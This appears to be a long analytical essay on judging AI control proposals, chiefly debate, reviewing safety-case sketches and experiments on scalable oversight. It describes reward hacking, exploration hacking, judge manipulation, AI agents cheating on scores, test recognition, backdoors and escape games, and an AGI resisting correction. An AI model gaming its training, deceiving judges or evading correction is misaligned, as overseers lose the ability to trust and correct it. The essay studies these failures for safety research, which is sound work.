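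The proposal gives a clear procedure and a clear reason to hope it will work. Hubinger also discusses several conditions for success, such as the quality of the judges and the length of the debates. But he doesn't say which job the trained system will do, how often it may be wrong, or how much damage a wrong answer could cause. A system that designs experiments for a human to review can safely make more mistakes than one that runs a power grid.

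### The setting in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues fill in those details. Their system is a slightly superhuman language model that an AI company uses internally for AI research. The bad outcome they examine in detail is sabotage of that research, for example through faked data or false conclusions.

The company runs two copies of the model. One advises researchers but can't run code. The other, called the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send the agent a question that would take a person perhaps 5 to 15 days to answer, such as how a piece of software should store the context it needs. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that call for value judgements because they expect human judges to be less systematically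 biased on technical ones.

Buhl and colleagues use a different version of debate from Hubinger's, called prover-estimator debate. Alice breaks her argument for an answer into subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to each. This is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues hope that the new scoring makes this a losing strategy, but their own argument doesn't depend on this protocol.

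Training continues while the system is in use. Every answer from the adviser and every action by the agent is debated, and the company regularly retrains the models on the results. The finished paper gets a stricter check. A specially trained version of the model debates it several times, and researchers use the paper only if it passes every time.

### The chain of claims

The argument that this arrangement is safe has four main claims:

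1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which each plays its best strategy against the other.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

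The second claim is hard to establish because people can't check most of the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that would generate every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about every line of argument. M would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows only one line, but skilled debaters choose it by anticipating where the others would lead. Its result is therefore evidence of what M would answer, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who would usually win. If debate gives the same answers as M, and M's answers are true, then debate gives true answers.

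The table breaks the four claims down further and marks what each part rests on.

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium. | A proof that Bob needs at most polynomially more computation than Alice | Needs a proof |
| 1b. Training has settled down. | Diminishing gains from more training, and outputs that look reasonable | Testable |
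| 1c. It has settled near the global equilibrium. | Evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would win | Assumption |
| 2a. Debate gives nearly the same answers as M. | A proof that covers obfuscated arguments | Needs a proof |
| 2b. M's way of arguing leads to the truth. | Theoretical arguments | Assumption |
| 2c. Human judges, and the models that simulate them, make few systematic errors. | Trial debates and tests of the simulating models | Assumption, partly testable |
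| 2d. Small changes in probabilities don't change M's answers. | None yet | Assumption |
| 3. The error rate stays below ε during use. | Frequent retraining on the results of debates | Testable, given claims 1 and 2 |
| 4a. Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. | Analysis of how an agent might attempt it | Assumption |
| 4b. The agent can't take Z bad actions in one run. | A calculation from ε and the number of actions | Follows if the bound on errors holds within each run |

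Claim 1c is the largest gap. A model might avoid certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but don't know how to rule it out. One is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's rewards then fell sharply, that would be direct evidence against the claim, because Bob must have had better strategies available and the debaters were not at an equilibrium.

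Some of the assumptions also have known counterexamples, at least in principle. An experienced researcher may know from practice that an experiment won't work but be unable to prove it by argument, so debate might miss some truths. A debater might also make a false conclusion look valid by defining a word differently in two subclaims. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. The consequences are milder if claim 2d fails, because the protocol then returns no answer to the affected questions, which makes it safe but less useful.

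### What the error limit allows

Claim 4 works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a more exact version of their argument would limit the total loss, compared with using an aligned system, to the order of

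ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is the loss from waiting for retraining. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks over time. The second term comes from mistakes that debate never corrects, and its average stays at ρε′. If a single decision could kill millions of people, ρ would be so large that even a very small ε′ would be unacceptable.

A bound on the average error rate might also fail to rule out a dangerous pattern of errors. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, that 1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors occur independently, an average run contains ten, and the chance of a run containing 50 is far below one in a trillion. But an agent that took no bad actions in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth would have the same average error rate. Claim 4b therefore needs a limit on errors within each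 run. It also needs the runs to be isolated, as Buhl and colleagues point out, because otherwise an agent could spread its sabotage over several runs.

The sketch relies on a low-stakes condition that is not expected to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. It also assumes that the model isn't capable enough to manipulate its own training by exploiting its knowledge of how training changes it. The sketch therefore applies to a fairly narrow range of capabilities. It may still cover an important case, since an early AGI under careful restrictions could do research on how to align its more powerful successors.

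Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines. They are unsure whether to call the sketch alignment or control in the narrow sense, because it relies mainly on training but treats every remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it. Either way, it is a control proposal in Berg's broad sense.

### Interpretability and corrigibility

Berg looked for conditions that any control proposal would have to meet, whatever the architecture or risk. He wants an AGI to pursue the right goals in the right ways for the right reasons, and he argues that this requires interpretability (people can translate the goals, ways and reasons into terms they understand) and corrigibility (people can change them if they are wrong). He doesn't think these two conditions are sufficient.

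He rates each condition by scope and ease. Scope is which of the three (goals, ways and reasons) people can interpret or correct, and ease is how hard it is to do so.

| Condition | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The AGI keeps redesigning itself and nobody has any idea what it is doing. | The AGI explains how it makes its decisions. |
| Corrigibility | The AGI keeps a copy of itself and uses it to undo any changes that people make. | The AGI notices that it has begun to want to manipulate people and corrects itself. |

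Most real cases would fall between these extremes. People might get a partial or unreliable interpretation, or be able to correct an AGI only by using a great deal of computation. An AGI could also do well on one part of the scale and badly on another. For example, people might understand its methods but not its reasons, as with Berg's example of an AGI that enacts good economic policies to win trust. That AGI could probably also give a very reassuring explanation of its decisions, so an explanation belongs in the best case only if people have independent reasons to believe it.

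Debate seems to need interpretability, even though the judge assesses arguments and never has to understand the model that produced them. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will take new techniques for examining a model's internals. Their plan also needs some corrigibility, because retraining can't keep the error rate down if the agent finds a way to disable it. This supports Berg's view that the two conditions apply to many different proposals, although one example can't show that they apply to all.

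### Applying the conditions to people

Berg also applies both conditions to the people who supervise an AGI. A supervisor has to turn what she wants into a reward or some other training signal, and if her goal is vague, nobody can examine it and replace it with a safer one. He notes that people don't understand themselves very well, which is why there is a science of psychology.

Human corrigibility is a supervisor's willingness to change a dangerous goal. She might refuse because she doesn't believe the goal is dangerous, cares more about it than about the danger, or hates being told she is wrong. Berg suspects that human corrigibility could be a more relevant and immediate problem than the corrigibility of AGI.

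Including people makes Berg's distinction between control and implementation harder to apply. Someone who wants a stubborn supervisor to change her goal might offer her money, threaten her with legal penalties or try to persuade her of the risk. Berg recommends the same methods for getting developers to adopt safeguards, and he describes implementation as a problem of engineering incentives. By his definitions, if a company paid an engineer one bonus for choosing safer goals and another for using debate, the first would be part of a control proposal and the second part of an implementation proposal.

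The bonus functions as a control proposal if it is meant to change the goal that someone gives an AGI, and as an implementation proposal if it is meant to change whether someone uses a safeguard. This distinction fails when the safeguard is itself a rule about goals, such as a list of forbidden goals, because getting the supervisor to follow the rule is then the same as getting her to choose a safer goal.

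### External control and self-control

Most control proposals assume that correction comes from outside the AGI, from a programmer or another AI that monitors it. Berg thinks researchers have neglected the alternative, an AGI that regulates itself. People regulate themselves when they resist a piece of cake for the sake of their health, so some algorithm in the brain must make it possible. Berg warns that self-control might require self-awareness, which could bring new dangers. Human self-control also often fails, so the analogy is only partly reassuring.

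Debate is a mixed case. Bob is a copy of Alice, so the same model produces both the answer and the criticism of it, but a human judge decides who wins.

A commenter on Berg's post attributed the neglect of self-control to how people picture an AGI. Many who discuss AGI risk imagine an opaque system that maximises a reward and that people can influence only from outside. The commenter wrote that most machine-learning and robotics researchers instead imagine a program whose motives and structure they control completely because they write it. Language models fit the second picture poorly, because developers write the code that trains a model but not what the model learns. Developers can still write the software around the model, such as a mechanism that shuts it down.

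### The problem of unlisted failures

In the comments on *paradigm building the hierarchical question framework*, Wentworth raises a further objection to specifications that begin with a named bad outcome. Berg tells researchers to predict the most likely bad outcomes and then find ways to prevent them. Wentworth thinks this could be actively harmful, because the failures that nobody foresaw are the ones that "kill us". Drawing on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, he says researchers should instead work out what they want and find a strategy that systematically achieves it. Such a strategy would rule out many failures at once, including ones nobody had thought of.

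Berg answered that this would make safety research pointless. He asked how anyone could avoid unknown dangers, even in theory, if those dangers will kill us. He argued that if somebody can describe a strategy for dealing with them, they are no longer entirely unknown. He added that he had already worked out what safety researchers want, which is to avoid existential catastrophe. Wentworth replied that he had meant what people want from an AGI.

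Wentworth is right that a strategy can prevent failures that nobody has identified. When the company in the debate sketch resets its data centre, it erases any plan the agent has stored there, whether or not anyone imagined that plan. Berg's reply doesn't account for this. A training goal can work the same way, because describing the model that developers want excludes every model that doesn't fit, without listing them.

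But Berg is right that general strategies don't remove the need to think about particular failures. The reset works only if the agent can't interfere with it, and Buhl and colleagues list such interference as a possible defeater. They also mention that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying model. Nobody would find either problem by thinking only about what they wanted from the system.

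Another commenter on the post, Robert, suggested that researchers should aim for good outcomes as well as avoiding bad ones. He compared the problem to a strategy game, in which a player who only tries to avoid losses is often already close to losing. Berg liked the idea but thought that safety researchers could call their work a success if they prevented existential catastrophe. He also thought that aiming for good outcomes would radically change the field's approach and was probably not the easiest route from where the field stood.

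The debate sketch combines the two approaches. Buhl and colleagues start with what they want, correct answers, and treat every error as potentially hostile so that they don't have to predict what each one would do. They then list ways the argument could fail. At two points they also need a side-claim that the list is complete, first for the ways M could give false answers and then for the ways the agent could cause harm. They would support the first side-claim with red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for flaws, and the second with expert advice. Both methods could find failures missing from the list, but neither could show that the list was complete.

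## Judging whether a control proposal would work if used

To judge whether a control proposal works, an evaluator has to set aside whether developers would use it properly. For example, if a laboratory adopts debate but rushes its judges and ends up with a dishonest model, that is weak evidence against debate. The evaluator may also need to be someone other than the developer.

### Two kinds of independence

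A judgement is logically independent of the developer if it assumes that whoever uses the proposal carries it out as specified. Such a judgement gives the proposal's effectiveness if used, which was 0.9 in the earlier example with five developers. Anyone can make one, including the developer's own engineers.

A judgement is institutionally independent if somebody other than the developer makes it. A company that has spent a great deal on a model has an interest in finding it safe. But an outsider can still make a logical mistake. For example, she might lower her estimate of a proposal's effectiveness because she expects the company to skip steps when implementing it. Her expectation may be right, but it belongs in her estimate of fidelity, and including it in both estimates counts the same problem twice.

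Assuming faithful use lets supporters of a bad proposal blame every failure on the people who carried it out. A good specification prevents this by stating exactly what care the proposal needs. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In preliminary runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. The limit is therefore part of the control proposal, and a developer who leaves it out is using a different proposal.

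Institutionally independent evaluators need access to the model, and how much they need depends on what they want to know. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones that try to thwart them. The researchers, who were at MIT, used prompts to tell the stronger models to act as adversaries. Fine-tuning the models to behave this way would have been more realistic, but many of them were proprietary and outsiders couldn't fine-tune them.

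For debate, the access required might look like this:

| Question | What an outside evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Do judges reach true conclusions after reading debates? | Permission to query the models, and questions with known answers |
| Does the model learn to exploit its judge during training? | The ability to train the model, or saved copies from each stage of the developer's training |
| Is a debater avoiding arguments that would win? | The ability to hold one debater fixed and train the other further |
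| Does the model argue well while hiding aims of its own? | The model's internal workings, and tools that can interpret them |

Almost anyone can investigate the first question, and university groups have done so. The others are much harder for outsiders to study. Kenton and colleagues used their company's own problems and training algorithm, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. Some of the most direct evidence about debate training therefore comes from a company that might adopt it. They openly report what went wrong, but readers have to rely on the company's account.

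### Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals

Hubinger's 2020 overview is a good example of logically independent judgement. He chose one version of each of eleven proposals and assessed them all on the same four questions. Two concern competitiveness (cost and usefulness). The other two concern outer alignment (whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective) and inner alignment (whether training would produce that model).

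To judge outer alignment, he usually considers what a training process would produce in the limit, with unlimited data and a large enough model. Six of the eleven proposals are forms of amplification, in which a person answers questions with the model's help and the model then learns from the result. If the model learns by imitation, the limit is an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Judging outer alignment then means asking whether such a tree would give safe answers, which people can discuss without building anything.

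Inner alignment usually depends on inspection, so that someone can notice when training has produced the wrong model or steer training away from producing it. The table gives Hubinger's assessment of seven of the proposals.

| Proposal | Would the ideal result be safe? | What would keep training on course? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Only if honest, cooperative behaviour does best in the training environment | Inspection after training, which would probably miss a model that was trying to fool it |
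| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | It depends on the people in the tree and how they behave | Inspections frequent enough to catch deception as it begins |
| Approval-based amplification, which rewards answers that the assisted person approves of | Hard to establish, since models might win approval with bad answers | Penalties during training for signs of danger |
| Microscope AI, in which people study what a predictive model has learned and act on it themselves | Probably not | Tools that detect any search for ways to achieve a goal |
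| STEM AI, which restricts a model to science and mathematics | Probably not | Stopping the model from considering other subjects, or from building models that would |
| Narrow reward modelling, which learns from human feedback what to reward in one domain | Very hard to tell | A person with transparency tools but no help from the model |
| AI safety via debate | Only if honest and helpful answers are the likeliest to win | Debaters who expose each other's deception |

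He keeps the criteria separate because a proposal can fail the outer alignment test and still turn out to be safe, as the entries for microscope AI and STEM AI show. He thinks both would probably be dangerous in the limit, but a real system never reaches the limit, and good enough inspection might stop it from becoming dangerous as it gets closer.

Hubinger didn't score or rank the proposals. He usually concluded that the answer depended on something nobody knew. When he wrote, the language model he cited as a recent success was GPT-2, and his assessment of debate rested almost entirely on argument. Researchers have since tested debate with hundreds of human judges and trained models to debate. They have learned a fair amount about its outer alignment and much less about its inner alignment.

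### Whether honesty wins debates

Debate is outer aligned if honest, helpful answers have the best chance of winning. Hubinger wrote that this could fail if more complicated arguments are harder to defend whether or not they are true, because a false answer would then sometimes win by being simpler to argue for.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Later theory has made the conditions for this more exact. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, which doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more. In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Both results can hold, because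 a guarantee about the debaters' computing power doesn't protect against a judge who is consistently wrong about something.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests with human judges, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

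Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the answers, which might be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The improvement from debate is therefore real, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and they still chose the false statement 42% of the time after reading a debate.

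The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched needs judges who make few systematic errors, and these judges were far from that standard. A company would presumably use trained experts and longer debates, but its questions would be harder, and an AGI might be much more persuasive than Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues found two ways to get better judgements. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Of the individual judgements that people were at least 85% confident in, three quarters were right, but these made up only just over a quarter of all judgements.

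A debater arguing for the wrong answer can also use rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to what the judge had read first. Across 369 human judges, these techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any single technique.

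Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point estimate is for tricks selected because they worked. Training would also select such tricks, because a debater learns to repeat whatever wins. But both debaters would learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out. The experiment can't show whether they would, because only one side in each debate used the tricks.

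### When AI judges benefit from debate

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so a developer would probably want AI systems to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Debate didn't significantly help any of the three small open-source models they tried, and it made one of them much worse.

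Earlier experiments had been similarly inconsistent. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and to help less when everyone had the same information. When only the debaters could see the text, they may just have been showing the judge useful passages. An AGI would also know things that its judge didn't, but it might not be able to point to a passage that proved them.

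Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a rule to predict when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, given everything the debaters had, then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

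In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised this score by between 7 and 16 percentage points compared with consultancy. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is useful in training because a model that gets rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions:

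1. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the authors don't think the finding applies neatly to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer. Still, the conditions are useful because a developer can test for them before relying on debate.

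They also give reason for both hope and concern about AGI. The critic would be a copy of the AGI, so it would very probably be better than the judge at spotting errors. But the judge would need to be able to check the critic's claims, which gets harder as they become more sophisticated. Much of the work people would want from an AGI also lacks the fixed test of correctness that a program or puzzle has.

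### What training does to the debaters

None of those experiments trained the debaters, so they show how models argue when asked to debate, but not what models would learn from thousands of rounds of trying to win. The DeepMind experiment with maths problems addresses this limitation.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique of it as Bob. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers also trained a model without Bob, so that the judge saw only the solution. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

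Without Bob, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is a typical case of reward hacking. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and held up as training continued. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the two methods:

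(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that debate's accuracy stayed at its peak than that the peak was higher. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

The judge in this experiment could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so the model it was judging became better than it but not vastly better. Reward hacking began sooner with a weaker judge, but adding a round in which Alice could answer the critique made up for this. That is encouraging, but nobody knows whether extra rounds would still be enough if the gap in ability between judge and model were as large as the one between a person and a superhuman AGI. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that their model became more accurate but its critic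 learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's team used easier problems, which its model had already largely mastered. They also think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

### Debaters that only appear honest

Even if honesty is the winning strategy in debate and Alice always answers honestly, she may be doing so only to gain trust, like Berg's AGI with the good economic policies. The judge's verdicts would not discourage this, because a sincere Alice would earn the same rewards.

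The transparency tools in Hubinger's version of debate are meant to catch such a model, but he saw two difficulties. One is that Bob has to argue for an answer he doesn't believe in, so training has to rule out deception aimed at people while requiring deception as part of the game. Hubinger suggested looking for per-episode myopia, which means that the model cares only about the current debate. A myopic debater would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. The other difficulty he saw is that myopia might be hard to enforce.

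The other difficulty is that a debater has to learn what deception looks like inside a model. This would seem to require examples, and someone would have to create deceptive models to get them, which developers are trying to avoid.

Researchers have since made some progress on the problem with Bob's role. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic who thinks a solution is correct can agree with it. Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. But they still rewarded him with whatever share of the votes Alice didn't get, so he gained whenever the judge rejected a correct solution.

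There has been little progress on the other problem since Hubinger wrote about it. These debate experiments didn't give the debaters tools for inspecting each other. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues used a prompt to make the model misaligned and then trained it as before. Accuracy improved despite the prompt, both with and without debate, and debate did better. This shows that training can override an instruction that lowers the model's reward. It is weak evidence about an AGI with a hidden aim, because such an AGI could pursue its aim by winning debates honestly. It would then lose no reward, so training would not act against the aim.

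### Overseeing much stronger systems

To measure how oversight holds up as the overseen system gets stronger, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. As in chess, they gave every model a rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

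They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap in general ability means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across such a gap.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
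|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as one of five villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Across a gap of this size, the judge gets almost no benefit from the debate. Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest of the games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while an overseer who guessed at random in the other games would almost never win. More hopefully, judges' ratings rose as the models became more capable while debaters' ratings hardly changed, which suggests that a good judge may still judge well when debaters are more persuasive.

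These estimates allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees one that is a little stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than covering the whole gap at once, but all of them have to succeed. For example, suppose that overseers have a 300-point advantage over opponents of the same general ability, and that both ratings rise point for point with general ability. An overseer facing a system 400 points stronger is then 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead each time, which gives it a 64% chance at each step and a 41% chance of succeeding at both. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 38%. If overseers had no advantage, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only 9% of the time.

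The estimates fall far short of the standards that Engels and colleagues mention for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. Even a low failure rate becomes a large risk if developers have to repeat the process. If each new attempt at oversight had a 1% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, and developers made four attempts a year, the chance of keeping control would fall to half after about 17 years.

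We shouldn't treat these numbers as forecasts for AGI, because they come from simple games, from models that have since been overtaken, and from a website's popularity ratings. The models were deceptive because they were prompted to be, and one that had learned deception in training might be better at it. In the coding game, the stronger models wrote more working backdoors but didn't hide them any better. To extend the results to AGI, we would have to assume that the trends continue in a straight line and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. We would also have to assume that the two debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their study.

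### Automated tests of many remedies

Hubinger compared eleven proposals by reasoning about them. Researchers can now test far more, at least for faults they know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and saw one another's results.

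Each training method had about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program tested the resulting model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

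Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could learn from their failures, whereas the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts on each problem, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. In three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities, so the agents faced weak competition there. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that automated researchers can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

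The results on the methods themselves are stronger. The researchers hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents, because the agents might have found tricks that worked only on the benchmarks they could practise on. The leading method improved the model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also helped with almost every problem when tested with Petri, a program that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

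In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on the Petri tests for the ten problems. The version that Anthropic released scores 72%.

A model that scores better on a test for deception may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against the second possibility in their experiments with larger models by rejecting any method that made the model more aware that it was being tested. This helps with awareness added by the training, but it doesn't remove any that the model already had. An AGI might recognise most tests, in which case good results would be little evidence of how it behaved elsewhere.

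The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. The monitoring system caught these attempts, and none affected the reported results, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they were doing. If an AGI did the research and wanted its successors to share a hidden aim, it would have much more reason to hide its cheating.

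The experiment also required that someone had already identified each problem and built a way to measure it, which nobody can do for a failure that first appears in AGI. Chen and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach. They also list failures that show up only after days of work, because these can't be tested hundreds of times. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which an AGI would almost certainly undergo.

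### The form of a sound verdict

"Debate works" is too vague to be right or wrong. A sound verdict carries over four items from the specification: the bad outcome, the kind of system, the range of capability and the assumptions. If the evidence comes from a comparison, the verdict also has to say what the proposal was better than. The DeepMind experiment, for example, supports something like this:

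- **Outcome:** Debate with critiques of at most 150 words reduces reward hacking, compared with training on the judge's unaided verdicts.
- **System:** It does so in a language model that learns to solve difficult maths problems by reinforcement learning.
- **Capability:** The model can be moderately better at the problems than its judge.
- **Assumptions:** The training lasts no longer than in the experiment, and the judge has no other weakness that longer training would teach the debaters to exploit.

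This verdict is much narrower than the claim that debate makes AI safe, but a developer can use it. If she switches to a stronger model or moves from mathematics to medical advice, she knows the verdict no longer covers her case and which part of it she must retest. Before using a new judge, she could check whether the critic is better at finding errors and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, as Elasky and colleagues recommend.

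Concluding that a proposal wouldn't work requires the same care. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading debates in which each side had to defend an assigned answer. That is a reason not to use it as a judge in such debates, but it doesn't show that AI judges in general don't benefit from debate.

At present, we can give only a conditional verdict on whether debate would work for an AGI. Debate would make sabotage unlikely if honest arguments reliably beat dishonest ones before the judges used, if training brings the debaters close to their best strategies, and if the AGI has no hidden aim that it could serve by debating honestly. The experiments give some support to the first condition, for tasks where people can check the answer and the judges are not much less capable than the debaters. They don't justify assigning a probability such as 0.9 to debate working.

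## Estimating what a control proposal costs its adopters

Suppose that debate doubles the price of training an AGI. The extra expense may well stop a developer from using debate, even though it doesn't make debate less effective. The cost comes from the proposal's design but affects safety only by influencing whether developers adopt it, so anyone planning the proposal's adoption needs to estimate that cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise says that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add to their existing training and only slightly reduces a model's general abilities.

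### Training and performance competitiveness

Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing its whole lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want an AGI to do.

Training competitiveness depends on who uses the proposal. A laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival could accept a method that delays it by four months, but a laboratory one month ahead could not. Performance competitiveness depends on what people want the AGI to do. For example, Hubinger considers a model trained to behave like a large group of people consulting one another. It would not be performance competitive if the tasks need flashes of insight that such a group can't reproduce.

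Without these two tests, the best proposal would be to do nothing, since a developer that builds no AGI can't cause a catastrophe with one. Hubinger rejects this because other developers would carry on, so the world would be no safer. He wants a safe system to also reduce the risk from other developers' systems, for example by showing them how to build a safe one or by helping with alignment research. His objection applies to one developer doing nothing. An agreement among all developers to stop would change what happens by default, and he treats it as a separate approach.

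### The alignment tax

markovial and Dakara, who wrote the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the subject, define the alignment tax as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. Despite the name, the cost need not be money. It also includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance. For anything measured in a single unit, we can write the tax as a fraction:

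tax = (cost of the safe system − cost of the unsafe system) / cost of the unsafe system.

If an unsafe system costs $100 million to train and an equally capable safe one costs $130 million, the tax is 30%.

Researchers usually measure lost performance by testing the same model twice. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training),

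where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A drop of five points is hard to compare with a bill for computing, so Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, suggested a conversion in 2022. He asked how much more computing the safer model would need when answering questions to get back to its old score. If it always needs two attempts instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%.

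*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a similar tradeoff for oversight, in which a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's abilities and be easier to monitor, but uses more compute. The paper calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax."

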